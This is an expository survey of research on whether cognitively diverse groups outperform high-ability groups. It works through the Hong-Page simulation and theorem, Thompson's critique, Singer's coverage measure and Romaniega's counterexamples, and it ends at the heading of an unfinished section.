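# Cognitive Diversity and Expertise in Groups That Solve Hard Problems

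## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Cognitive diversity is the variety in how a group's members represent a problem and search for solutions. Economists, philosophers and political theorists disagree over whether a group facing a hard problem gains more from this variety or from its members' individual talent. Much of the dispute goes back to an imagined hiring decision in Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). An organisation with a hard problem tests 1,000 applicants on their ability to solve it. The scores run from 60% to 90%, so every applicant is capable. The organisation can hire the top scorer, the next twenty in the ranking, or twenty people drawn at random from the whole pool.

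Earlier research supported hiring the high-scoring twenty over the single top scorer, because twenty people search more widely than one, but it gave little guidance on choosing between the high-scoring twenty and the random twenty. Hong and Page answer that, under conditions they set out, the organisation should hire the random twenty. They argue that in a large pool, the people at the very top of the ranking tend to think alike, so each adds little to what the others have tried. They support this answer with a computer simulation and a theorem. Everyone in the pool scored at least 60%, so the random twenty are a sample of capable people, not of the general public. Hong and Page also leave out any difficulty the twenty may have in communicating with one another.

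*Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2012), by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, applies the idea to politics. She argues that, other things equal, a deliberating group becomes smarter when it includes more people, because they bring more ways of thinking. Up to a point, this holds even if the newcomers lower the group's average ability, and she concludes that an assembly chosen by lot may deliberate better than an elected one. As an illustration, she thinks a team made up of a crossword specialist, a mathematician, a poet and a computer scientist is more likely to crack a code than five very good mathematicians. Landemore calls the argument "purely a priori" and grants that applying it to actual democracies would first require showing when its assumptions hold.

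The opposing claim is that hard problems should go to the people who know most about them. Plato wanted philosophers to rule for this reason, and the philosopher Jason Brennan defends a milder version in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). He argues that forcing people to live with the choices of incompetent voters is wrong, just as it would be wrong to force them to undergo surgery by an incompetent surgeon or sail with an incompetent captain. His competence principle covers decisions that deprive people of life, liberty or property by force, or that greatly change their prospects. Under this principle, such a decision is unjust unless competent and morally reasonable people make it in a competent and reasonable way. A jury that ignored the evidence therefore has no authority over the defendant, even if its verdict is correct. Brennan concludes that a moderate epistocracy, in which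 only citizens of sufficient political competence may vote, would be less unjust than universal suffrage.

Brennan's argument is partly about rights, and no simulation could refute that part. But it also depends on whether competence belongs to individuals or to the group. If it belongs to individuals, the way to get a competent body is to select its members for what they know. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), Landemore denies this for most political questions. She argues that the most reliable knower is the group as a whole, not any part of it that someone could pick out beforehand. Brennan and Landemore later debated this in a book, *Debating Democracy* (2021). Whether Landemore is right about groups is a factual question, and answering it requires more exact terms than "smart" and "expert".

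### Ability, expertise and two kinds of diversity

Hong and Page treat a problem as a large set of possible solutions, each with a value. In one of their examples, the solutions are all the designs for a petrol engine, and a design's value is its efficiency. A person working on the problem has a way of representing the designs, which they call a perspective, and a heuristic, which is a rule for choosing which alternatives to try next from a given solution. Suppose one engineer habitually varies the fuel mixture and another varies the shape of the cylinder. Each keeps going until nothing she tries is an improvement. If a better design exists, the one she stopped at is a local optimum for her, but not necessarily for her colleague, who may immediately see how to improve it.

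Ability is how well a person or a search rule does alone on a given problem, averaged over the search's possible starting points. Expertise, in the ordinary sense, is ability that carries over to other problems of the same kind. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, give the example of someone who judges the fuel efficiency of cars. If she is an expert, she should do well on the models of 2015 and 2017 as well as those of 2016. A person can have ability without expertise if her habits happen to suit the problem in front of her, and Grim and colleagues think this is true of the best performers in the Hong-Page simulation. In the hiring case, a high test score could reflect ability alone or expertise as well, and the employer is paying for whatever part of that ability carries over to the job.

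Hong and Page use the term "functional diversity" for cognitive diversity. It covers differences in both perspectives and heuristics. Two engineers may picture an engine differently, or picture it the same way but try different changes. Landemore adds differences in the models people use to infer causes and make predictions. These differences can come from where people live. She notes that people who live in Chicago tend to overestimate the size of Milwaukee, while people from smaller towns tend to underestimate it, because both groups start from the place they know.

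Identity diversity means differences in demographic traits and background, such as gender, ethnicity or age. Landemore expects it to correlate with cognitive diversity, since people's lives shape how they think, but she treats identity as only one possible cause of cognitive diversity and differences of opinion as a symptom of it. Neither identity nor opinion is a reliable sign of cognitive diversity. Six people of different ethnic backgrounds who all trained in the same department may attack a problem with the same methods, and two people who disagree loudly about a policy may have reached their opinions by the same route. Landemore also separates cognitive diversity from diversity of goals. In one of her examples, neighbours looking for a way to stop muggings on a bridge all wanted the same thing, and having different goals would have made their task harder.

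Hong and Page's proofs and simulations concern only cognitive diversity. An employer who wants to apply their result to a group with varied backgrounds needs separate evidence that its members also think differently. Hong and Page also warn that people of different backgrounds who work together often quarrel more, have more trouble communicating, and trust and respect each other less. These problems do not appear in their model, where members pass solutions to each other without difficulty.

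Cognitive diversity may also have a drawback, because people who represent a problem in very different ways can find each other's solutions hard to understand. For that reason, Hong and Page suggest that a firm might hire people with similar perspectives but different heuristics. This is a concession, because such a group keeps only part of the variety that is supposed to make the random twenty so good.

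### Searching, estimating and voting

"The wisdom of crowds" is more than one phenomenon, though people often cite it as if it were one. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, the philosopher Hein Duijf separates three kinds of group problem: finding the best of thousands of options, estimating a quantity, and choosing between a few options. Different mechanisms can make a group succeed at each, and a result about one does not transfer to another without further argument.

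The engine designers are conducting a search, where a single good idea can be enough because one member who sees an improvement can move the whole group to it. But the others must be able to recognise the improvement when they see it. Landemore describes this assumption as the presence of an "oracle", some person, machine or shared intuition that gives the true value of any proposal with little effort. A test bench comes close to being an oracle for fuel efficiency, but nothing comes close for a tax reform, at least until the reform has run for some years.

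Estimating works by averaging. The classic case, which Duijf takes from Francis Galton's report of 1907, is a crowd guessing the weight of an ox: the average of the many guesses was more accurate than the estimates of individual experts. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that the animal weighs 1,000 pounds and two people guess 940 and 1,100. They are wrong by 60 and by 100, but their average, 1,020, is wrong by only 20. Now let the guesses be 1,060 and 1,100. The individual errors are the same size as before, yet the average is wrong by 80, because both people erred on the same side. In general the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their guesses:

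(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

In the first case this is 6,800 − 6,400 = 400, the square of 20; in the second it is 6,800 − 400 = 6,400, the square of 80. Individual accuracy and variety count equally in the formula, which is what Landemore means when she writes that cognitive diversity matters as much as ability for predictions, whereas in problem solving it matters more. Nobody in the crowd has to recognise a good guess for this to work, but a person who knows the exact weight has no more influence on the average than anyone else.

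The oldest theory concerns voting between two options. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote can be more reliable than the individual voters. The simplest version of his jury theorem assumes that one option is correct, each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and the voters err independently. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right in 64.8% of cases with three voters, about 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. The gain in reliability also depends on independence. If all 101 voters take their opinion from the same newspaper, the majority is right exactly as often as the newspaper.

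In Condorcet's theorem, a group's accuracy comes from the number of voters, who need not think differently as long as their mistakes are independent. Landemore prefers an account in which voters judge by different considerations, so that one tends to be right where another is wrong. Even three people can then gain a good deal from pooling their judgments. She concedes that both accounts fail when voters share prejudices, because a majority then amplifies the mistake.

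Hong and Page's search theorem does not apply to a vote between two options. Weymark (2015), in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, proved that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold in that case. The theorem requires a problem so difficult that every member sometimes fails to reach the best option. With two options, a member can fail only by getting stuck at the worse one, so every member gets stuck there. But the theorem also requires that wherever one member is stuck, some other member can find an improvement, which is impossible if every member is stuck at the worse option.

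Three years before Weymark's proof, Landemore had assigned searching and voting to different stages of politics. Citizens or representatives first deliberate, which is a search for solutions, and then vote, which she treats as a collective prediction about which solution is best. Her example from the film *Twelve Angry Men* shows how closely the stages can be intertwined. One juror doubts that the defendant is guilty. He would have lost eleven to one if the jurors had decided by a show of hands at the start, but by the end of the discussion he has persuaded the other eleven. Although the verdict has only two options, the jurors discuss a much larger set of possible readings of the evidence, and one doubter is enough to start that search.

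### Blind spots

In Hong and Page's model, a group can get stuck only at a solution that is a local optimum for every member, because anyone who saw an improvement would move the group on. This holds whatever procedure the members follow. Similarly, a group has a blind spot when there is a flaw or an option that no member notices. Whether it has one depends on how its members' oversights overlap, which can't be determined from their average score.

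Suppose five reviewers examine a design with ten flaws, and each finds eight. If all five miss the same two flaws, the panel misses two. If they miss different flaws, so that each flaw is found by at least one reviewer, the panel misses none. The average reviewer finds eight flaws in both cases. Even a panel of five whose members find only six flaws each will do better than the first panel if together they find all ten.

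For many purposes the average is still the right measure. An engine slightly worse than the best possible one burns slightly more fuel, which a firm can tolerate. But for a body that reviews dangerous decisions, such as whether to license a reactor or release a powerful AI system, a single oversight can be catastrophic. If one of the ten flaws would destroy the plant, finding the other nine does not make up for missing it. Such a body has reason to ask what a candidate would notice that its present members do not, and to give this more weight than it would in ordinary hiring. Hong and Page similarly conclude that a problem solver's value to a group depends on who else is in it, and that how differently she thinks may matter more than how well she does alone.

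An unusual reviewer is worth having only if her different approach leads her to real flaws and the others take her seriously when it does. If one member of twelve sees a fatal flaw and the rest outvote her, the panel had no blind spot in the sense defined here, but the plant is still lost. That panel needed a rule requiring it to investigate a lone objection before voting, and a more varied membership would not have helped.

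## How random groups beat the best searchers in the Hong-Page simulation

Hong and Page used a computer simulation to compare a random group of problem solvers with a group of top scorers. Grim and colleagues regard this simulation, more than the theorem published with it, as the main support for the claim that diversity can beat ability. Each problem solver is a short list of numbers, simple enough that anyone can work out exactly where a group gets stuck and why.

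### A single searcher

The problem is a circle of numbered points. A computer gives each point a random value between 0 and 100 without regard to its neighbours, so a point worth 95 may lie between one worth 3 and one worth 41. The searchers want to find the point with the highest value. They all picture the problem as the same circle and differ only in their heuristics. (Hong and Page mention another experiment, on a different problem, in which the searchers shared a heuristic and differed in perspective. The results were similar.)

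A heuristic is an ordered list of k different step sizes, each a whole number from 1 to l. In the main experiments, k is 3, l is 12 or 20, and the circle has 2,000 points. A searcher first checks the point that is her first step size clockwise from her current point. If it has a higher value, she moves there; otherwise she stays. She then tries her second step from her current point, then her third, and then returns to the first. She stops when none of the three steps from the same point leads to a higher value.

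Hong and Page give the example of a searcher with the heuristic (1, 4, 11) who starts at point 194 on a smaller circle of 200 points. Suppose point 194 is worth 40. She first looks one step ahead at point 195, which is worth only 22, so she stays. Her second step leads to point 198, which is worth 63, so she moves there. Her third step leads past point 200 to point 9 (198 + 11 − 200 = 9), which is worth 88, so she moves again. She then returns to her first step and checks points 10, 13 and 20 in turn. If all three are worth less than 88, she stops at point 9. Even if point 11 is worth 97, she will never look at it, because she has no step of 2.

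When she starts from 194, she stops at point 9, which is a local optimum for her. Her ability is the average value of the points where she stops, taken over all starting points. The order of her steps affects this average, because a searcher with the heuristic (4, 1, 11) may take a different route from 194 and stop somewhere else. But the order doesn't affect which points are local optima. A searcher stops only after all her steps have failed, so (1, 4, 11) and (11, 4, 1) have the same local optima.

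Each searcher can get stuck at about 500 of the 2,000 points on the circle. These are her local optima, the points with a higher value than any of the three points she can see from them. Because the values are random, each point has a one in four chance of being a local optimum for her.

### How the group works together

In the version that Hong and Page report, the searchers work in a relay. The first searches until she is stuck, the second starts from the point where the first stopped, and so on through the group. After the last member's turn, the first tries again. In the example above, a colleague with a step of 2 would take over at point 9 and move to point 11. The search ends when nobody can improve on the current point, making it a local optimum for every member.

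A new member can therefore remove some of the group's possible stopping points, but she cannot add any. If she gets stuck at the same points as someone already in the group, she removes none, however good she is on her own.

The alternative is a tournament, in which all members search from the same point at the same time and the best point any of them finds becomes the starting point for the next round. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla start at a point worth 60. From there, Ann would reach a point worth 70, Ben one worth 90 and Carla one worth 65. In a relay that begins with Ann, the group moves to 70, and Ben then searches from there and may never find the point worth 90. In a tournament, the group continues from 90. The tournament group will not necessarily finish higher, since a path from 70 might have led to a point worth 95 that nobody can reach from 90.

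A tournament has the same possible stopping points as a relay, but the group may reach a different one from a given start. Hong and Page found that their result did not seem to depend on the procedure. Grim and colleagues confirm that random groups win with both procedures when the values are random. On smoother landscapes, however, they find that the procedure matters a good deal, and a tournament favours random groups more than a relay does.

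### The results

There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible three-step heuristics when l = 12, and 6,840 when l = 20. Hong and Page ranked all of them by ability, then compared a group of the best searchers with a group of the same size picked at random from the whole pool.

They also measured how different the members of each group were. Their measure, pairwise diversity, is the share of positions in which two heuristics have different numbers:

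pairwise diversity = (positions in which the two heuristics differ) ÷ k

The heuristics (1, 2, 5) and (1, 4, 5) differ in one position out of three, so their pairwise diversity is one third. A group's diversity is the average pairwise diversity over all pairs of members. The results below are averages over 50 trials.

| Group size and largest step | Score of the best | Score of the random group | Pairwise diversity of the best | Pairwise diversity of the random group |
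|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 searchers, l = 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 searchers, l = 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 searchers, l = 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The random group won in all three settings. Its lead was about 2 points with ten members, about 1 point with twenty, and about 2.5 points when the searchers could take steps of up to 20. Hong and Page also varied l from 6 to 20, k from 2 to 7, and the number of points on the landscape from 200 to 10,000, and found similar patterns. Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 random landscapes. The groups of the best searchers averaged 92.53 and the random groups 94.82, and the random group was ahead in 97.6% of runs.

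The best searchers lose because they are too much alike. Grim and colleagues list the nine best heuristics on several landscapes. On the first, all nine consist of the steps 4 and 12 plus one other, in various orders. The other step is 5 in four of them, 2 in three and 6 in two, so the nine searchers together use only five of the twelve possible steps. Steps of 4 and 12 happened to lead to good points on that landscape, so every searcher who had both scored well. On the next two landscapes, neither step appears in any of the nine best heuristics.

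The random group's greater variety also comes with only a small loss in individual ability. In one run with l = 12, which Hong and Page report in detail, the best of all 1,320 searchers scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 as individuals, 1.5 points more than the ten random searchers, who averaged 85.6. Working together, the random ten reached 94.7, 1.5 points more than the 93.2 reached by the ten best.

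In the hiring story, by contrast, the applicants' scores ran from 60% to 90%, so an employer who chose at random could give up far more individual ability than the random group ever does in the simulation. Ability varies so little in the simulation because every searcher has three steps and, on a circle of random values, one step is better than another only by luck. The simulation shows that variety can outweigh a small difference in ability, but not whether it would outweigh one ten times as large.

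### Thompson's objection

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both the theorem and the simulation. When she ran the simulation herself, the random group also won, but she disputes Hong and Page's claim that it won because it was diverse. She argues that it won because it was random.

She points out that random choices often improve algorithms. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied this effect for decades, and some well-known methods for testing whether a number is prime depend on it. She also accuses Hong and Page of confusing correlation with causation. The random group scored higher on a measure they called "diversity", but this does not show that it won for that reason.

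Thompson then tested Hong and Page's explanation. If diversity causes the random groups' success, a group with the greatest possible diversity should do even better. She built several groups of ten with the maximum pairwise diversity, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She remarks that, by Hong and Page's own style of reasoning, one might conclude that randomness trumps diversity.

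Pairwise diversity counts the positions in which two lists of numbers disagree, and she also argues that nothing in the mathematics makes "diversity" the right name for this. One could just as well call it "hostility" and conclude that an employer should hire people who dislike each other.

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects her mathematical criticisms of the theorem as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity. But he thinks her discussion of randomisation has considerable value for people who use Hong and Page's result to defend democracy.

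Thompson's test is a good one, because if more of something does not improve a group, that thing is probably not what made the group good. Pairwise diversity fails the test, but it is an odd measure to test because it depends on the order of the steps. The heuristics (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) are maximally different under Hong and Page's formula, since they disagree in all three positions. Yet searchers using them get stuck at exactly the same points, so neither can ever help the other out of a local optimum.

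### Singer's reply

The philosopher Daniel Singer answered Thompson in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). He measures a group's diversity by its coverage, the share of available steps that at least one member uses. A group of ten with l = 20 has full coverage if every step from 1 to 20 appears in its members' heuristics, in any position.

Coverage is directly connected to getting stuck. A group stops at a point only if none of its members' steps leads to a higher one. It doesn't matter who has a step, in which position, or how many members share it. Two groups that use the same set of steps therefore have exactly the same possible stopping points, whatever their pairwise diversity. This also makes Thompson's argument about names much weaker against coverage, which would still be the number of different steps a group tries before it stops even if someone renamed it "hostility".

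Grim and colleagues, including Singer, put coverage to the kind of test that pairwise diversity had failed. They built groups by a fixed, non-random rule so that the members together used as many different steps as possible. These groups did significantly better than random ones. Removing randomness should not have helped if it were the source of the random group's success.

Thompson's article lists the ten best heuristics from one run with l = 20 and a sample group of ten random ones. Each group has 45 pairs of members, and each pair can disagree in up to three positions, so the highest possible total number of disagreements is 135. She reports a total of 131 for the random group and 120 for the best, so the two groups are quite close on this measure.

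By this reference's count from her lists, the random group uses 19 of the 20 possible steps, all except step 4, while the best group uses only 10 (1, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 13, 14 and 17). Three of the best group's members are (10, 6, 17), (17, 10, 6) and (6, 10, 17), which are the same three steps in different orders. Compared pair by pair, these three differ in seven of nine positions, so they add a good deal to the group's pairwise diversity. But when one of them is stuck, the other two are stuck as well, so the group would have the same possible stopping points with only one of them.

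One can also estimate how much this difference in coverage matters. A group that uses m different steps can stop only at a point with a higher value than the m points it can reach from there. With random values, this is true of one point in m + 1, and such points have an average value of 100 × (m + 1)/(m + 2). On a circle of 2,000 points, a group with 10 steps would have about 182 possible stopping points with an average value of 91.7. A group with 19 steps would have 100, with an average value of 95.2. Groups in the simulation score somewhat higher than these averages because searchers move only uphill and more starting points lead to the higher stopping points.

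The contrast between Thompson's two groups is sharper than usual. Each random searcher uses three of the 20 steps, so it lacks any given step with a probability of 17/20. The probability that all ten searchers lack that step is (17/20)¹⁰, or about 20%. Ten random searchers therefore use about 16 of the 20 steps on average, and a group that uses 19 is unusually broad.

The same arithmetic accounts for the pattern in Hong and Page's results. With l = 12, ten random searchers use on average 11.3 of the 12 possible steps. Ten more searchers can add almost no new steps, and doubling the random group to twenty raised its score only from 94.53 to 94.72. The best group had more steps left to gain, and doubling its size raised its score from 92.56 to 93.78. With l = 20, ten random searchers use about 16 different steps instead of 11, and their score rises from 94.53 to 96.08.

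Coverage may also explain why Thompson's maximally diverse groups did badly. Consider the ten heuristics (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (8, 9, 10), then (9, 10, 1) and (10, 1, 2). No two of them agree in any position, so their total pairwise diversity is the full 135. But together they use only the steps from 1 to 10, no more than Thompson's best group uses, so they lack half of the possible ways out.

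It is less certain that this happened in her test. Thompson does not list her maximally diverse groups, although she offered her code to anyone who asked. If she had picked them at random from all the groups with maximum pairwise diversity, they would have used about 17 or 18 steps on average. Ordinary random groups use fewer, so on Singer's account her diverse groups should usually have won. Her finding fits his explanation only if she built her groups in a way that repeated the same steps, as the example does. The direct test by Grim and colleagues is better evidence for coverage.

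Randomness plays a modest role. Drawing members by lot is an easy way to get a group with good coverage when nobody knows which steps the candidates use, but someone who did know could do better with fewer people. With l = 12, the four searchers (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6), (7, 8, 9) and (10, 11, 12) cover every step between them, so adding the rest of the pool of 1,320 would not remove any stopping points. Similarly, an employer who could see how each applicant works would choose people whose methods complement each other instead of drawing lots.

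### Is the task too contrived?

Thompson also objects that the task is artificial. She points out that a simple method, checking every point on the circle and taking the highest, always solves it. She argues that this method has the highest ability and that no combination of other methods can beat it.

This is a weak objection to the model. Hong and Page's 2,000 points represent a problem with too many possible solutions to list. For example, nobody can build and test every possible petrol engine. Hong and Page assume that each searcher can look at only a few alternatives from any point, because otherwise a group would have nothing to contribute.

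The objection becomes stronger if the rival is less extreme. A single searcher who had all 20 steps would have the same possible stopping points as a group with full coverage, and she would need no colleagues. The simulation has no such searcher, because Hong and Page give everyone the same number of steps. Among people, however, ability often partly means knowing more methods. A very good doctor may think of more possible diagnoses than a mediocre one. An employer who hires the top scorers may therefore also get some extra coverage.

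A second rival is a person who guesses at random. The values are independent, so every untried point is equally promising. By this reference's own calculation, a person who checks 18 random points and keeps the best averages 100 × 18/19, or 94.7. That is slightly more than ten random searchers achieve with l = 12. With 25 guesses she averages 96.2, slightly more than the random ten achieve with l = 20. A relay of ten makes 30 checks just to confirm that everyone is stuck, though many of these checks are repeats. So on a circle of random values the searchers' heuristics have no advantage over guessing. Coverage helps a group because it makes the group try more new points before it stops.

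The part of Thompson's complaint that holds up is that Hong and Page chose a task in which nobody can be skilled, since nothing about one point gives any clue to the value of another. An experienced engine designer knows which changes are likely to work because similar changes worked on similar engines. A fair comparison between diversity and that kind of skill requires a landscape with some pattern.

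Thompson goes further, saying that it is inappropriate to equate mathematical quantities with human attributes at all. Grim and colleagues reply that one could say the same about almost any computer model in the social sciences, and they are right that this alone is no reason to dismiss the simulation. A model with unrealistic parts can still show that something is possible. This one shows that the best group need not consist of the best individuals, because good performers may all get stuck in the same places. That explanation does not depend on people being lists of numbers.

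The simulation shows that a random group can beat the best searchers, but many readers have taken this as a general rule. Reijula and Kuorikoski, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), replicated and analysed both the circle model and a related one in which solutions are strings of binary digits. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that neither model gives reliable evidence of when it does. An employer filling a vacancy would need to know how much the candidates differ in ability, how much their methods overlap, and whether experience with earlier problems helps with the next one. Hong and Page's circle model fixes all three in advance, each in a way that favours the random group.

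## What the diversity-trumps-ability theorem proves

Hong and Page published a theorem with their simulation and offered it as an explanation for the random group's success. Page later wrote that "diversity trumps ability" is true just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true, a comparison that Thompson quotes and attacks. The theorem holds once a slip in its notation is corrected. But its group of "the best" consists of copies of a single solver, so it doesn't show whether twenty random applicants would beat the twenty with the highest scores.

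### The assumptions

For the theorem, Hong and Page describe a solver only by where her search ends. Each solution x in a finite set X has a value V(x) between 0 and 1, and only the best solution, x*, has the value 1. A solver is a rule φ that takes each starting solution x to the solution φ(x) where her search stops. Her ability is the average of V(φ(x)) over all starting solutions. Hong and Page then make four assumptions about the pool of solvers.

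| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | No solver makes a solution worse, and searching again from where she stopped gets her no further | V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) and φ(φ(x)) = φ(x), for every φ and x |
| Difficulty | No solver always succeeds | For every φ there is an x with φ(x) ≠ x* |
| Diversity | Someone in the pool can improve every imperfect solution | For every x ≠ x* there is a φ with φ(x) ≠ x |
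| Uniqueness | One solver is better on average than all the others | Exactly one φ has the highest average V(φ(x)) |

The first assumption is Hong and Page's version of "agents are intelligent", but even a solver who always stays where she starts would meet it.

The diversity assumption is much more demanding. It requires that, wherever the search has got to, at least one person in the pool can see how to continue. This is a condition on the pool as a whole, and it doesn't specify how different any two members must be.

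These people can be very weak individually. Imagine 100 solutions with the values 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and 99 solvers who each know a single improvement. The first can turn the worst solution into the second worst, the next can turn that into the third worst, and so on. Each solver alone averages about 0.505, practically the same as someone who does nothing. Together they climb to the best solution from any starting point. (To satisfy the uniqueness assumption, one of them must know slightly more than the rest.)

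### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares two groups of N₁ solvers. The first group is drawn at random from the pool. Each draw can produce any type of solver, and the same type can come up repeatedly. The second group consists of the N₁ most able solvers from a separate, larger series of N draws. Hong and Page prove that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N for which the first group performs better than the second.

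Thompson explains the proof with a die. Suppose the pool contains six types of solver, numbered 1 to 6, and type 1 is the best. Group A consists of fifty solvers, each chosen by throwing the die and recruiting a solver of the type that comes up. The group almost certainly includes all six types, since the chance that at least one is missing is about 1 in 1,500. By the diversity assumption, the six types together can always improve an imperfect solution, so with all six present, group A always reaches the best one.

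If we throw the die 10,000 times, type 1 will come up about 1,667 times, so the fifty best solvers, group B, are all of type 1. When one of them gets stuck, the next gets stuck in the same place, so all fifty together do exactly as well as one. By the difficulty assumption, type 1 fails from at least one starting point, so group B sometimes fails. Group A is better because it always succeeds.

Hong and Page prove this for a pool with any finite number of types. Let m be the probability of drawing the rarest type. At any imperfect solution, at least one type would move on, so a random recruit is stuck there with a probability of at most 1 − m. The probability that n independent recruits are all stuck there is at most (1 − m)ⁿ. With |X| solutions in total, the probability that the recruits share any stopping point short of the best is therefore at most

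(|X| − 1) × (1 − m)ⁿ

This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a large enough random group reaches the best solution from every start. For the other group, Hong and Page use the law of large numbers. As N grows, the share of the best type approaches its expected proportion, so there are eventually enough copies to fill all N₁ places.

The theorem doesn't specify N₁ or N in advance. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that N₁ depends on which solvers happen to be drawn, because one keeps recruiting until the random group contains the solvers it needs. One also enlarges N until copies of the best solver fill the other group. The employer in the hiring story has 1,000 applicants and twenty places, and she can't change either number to suit the proof. If the pool contained 1,000 equally common types, she would need about 20,000 applicants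 before she could expect twenty copies of the best one.

### An example with four solutions

Romaniega gives an example small enough to work through completely, with four solutions, a to d, and three solvers. The table shows where each solver stops from each starting solution.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
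| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 stops at b, b, d and d, so her ability is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 3/4. Solvers 2 and 3 each average 11/16, so solver 1 is the unique best. None of the three always reaches d, and at each of the other solutions at least one of them can find an improvement, so all the assumptions hold.

A hundred copies of solver 1 still average 3/4, because they all get stuck at b. The three solvers together reach d from every start, so their average is 1. From a, for example, solver 1 moves the group to b, solver 2 moves it to c, and solver 1 then moves it to d.

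One can work out the results for pairs from the same table:

| Group | Where it can get stuck | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Solver 1, or any number of copies | b | 12/16 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | b | 12/16 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | c | 13/16 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | nowhere short of d | 16/16 |

Solvers 2 and 3 have the same ability, but only solver 2 helps solver 1. Solver 1 always succeeds with solver 2 as a partner, but solver 3 gets stuck at b, just as solver 1 does.

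The January 2025 version of Romaniega's paper still includes his remark that a random group without solver 1 cannot outperform her in this example. The remark is wrong if one compares average values, as Hong and Page do in their theorem, because solvers 2 and 3 together average 13/16 and solver 1 averages 12/16. It is true in the sense Romaniega uses in his simplest version of the theorem, where a group does better than the best solver if it reaches the best solution from some start where she fails. Solvers 2 and 3 reach d only if they start there, while solver 1 also reaches it from c.

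The comparison that matters depends on the problem. Someone who wants a more efficient engine should prefer solvers 2 and 3, because they always give her at least 3/4. But a nearly correct combination won't open a safe, so solver 1 is better for that problem.

Thompson objects that it is unsurprising that a group containing the best solver and some others beats copies of the best solver. The large random groups in the proof do contain the best solver, but the example shows that two weaker solvers can also win without her. The random group does not always have to be large, either. In the example, a group beats any number of copies of solver 1 if it includes solver 2 and at least one solver of another type. If the three types are equally common, three random recruits meet this condition two-thirds of the time, and ten do so about 98% of the time.

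### Two errors in the original

Thompson found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page first stated it. In her counterexample, two of the four solutions have the same value.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | d | c | b |
| b | 2 | b | c | b |
| c | 2 | c | c | b |
| d | 3 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 averages 5/2 and the others 9/4. At every solution except d, at least one solver moves to a different solution, so the diversity assumption holds as written. But a group that starts at b never gets to d, because solver 2 moves it to c, solver 3 moves it back to b, and they can repeat this forever. All three together do no better than solver 1 alone.

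The error is in the symbols φ(x) ≠ x, which require only that some solver moves to a different solution. If two solutions are equally good, a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything. Thompson repairs the theorem by requiring that no two solutions have the same value. Another repair is to allow ties but require that some solver finds a strictly better solution.

In a 2015 letter that Romaniega quotes, Page replied that the counterexample violates a condition in his book. As the letter states it, the condition is that some solvers can find a solution of higher value whenever the current one is not the best. Romaniega objects that the book instead requires that every solution except the best "is not a local optimum" for some solvers. Whether this excludes the counterexample depends on the definition of a local optimum. Early in their article, Hong and Page define it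 as a solution that a searcher cannot improve. By that definition, b is a local optimum for all three solvers, so the condition excludes the counterexample, as Page claimed. In the section with the theorem, however, they use the term for any point where a solver's search can stop. Solver 2 never stops at b, so under this definition the counterexample stands.

Kuehn (*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*) thinks that a tie-breaking rule is enough. In a passage that Romaniega quotes, he says that a shopper who is indifferent between another apple and another orange still makes it to the cashier. Romaniega answers that such a rule can only choose between b and c, and the group needs to reach d. Suppose the rule ranks c just above b. Solver 3's move from c to b now makes the solution worse, which the first assumption forbids. If she stays at c instead, nobody can leave c, and the diversity assumption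 fails. Kuehn is therefore right that the rule saves the theorem, but it does so because Thompson's solvers no longer meet the theorem's assumptions. Romaniega is right that the rule doesn't help them find d.

Hong and Page's verbal summary of the assumption already said that someone "can find an improvement", so this was a slip in notation and easy to correct. Romaniega argues that the correction reveals a more serious problem, which is that the theorem never required diversity, only a more "able" solver who can improve on the others' work. But in his own example, solver 2, who is less able on average, helps solver 1 at b. The theorem requires a solver who can help at the point where the others are stuck.

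Romaniega found a second error, in Hong and Page's claim that the uniqueness assumption holds automatically if no two solutions have the same value and all starting points are equally likely. For example, two solvers can tie for best when solutions a, b, c and d are worth 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Starting from each in turn, one solver stops at a, b, d and d, and the other at c, c, c and d, so both average 0.625. Together they always reach d, because the second solver gets from a or b to c and the first gets from c to d, so no random group can do better.

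An exact tie like this is a coincidence, but no test of ability is perfectly precise, and Romaniega notes that several people may share the top place within the test's margin of error. An employer who hired all of them might get exactly the pair in this example. Without the uniqueness assumption, then, the group of the best might contain two people who think differently.

### Is the theorem trivial?

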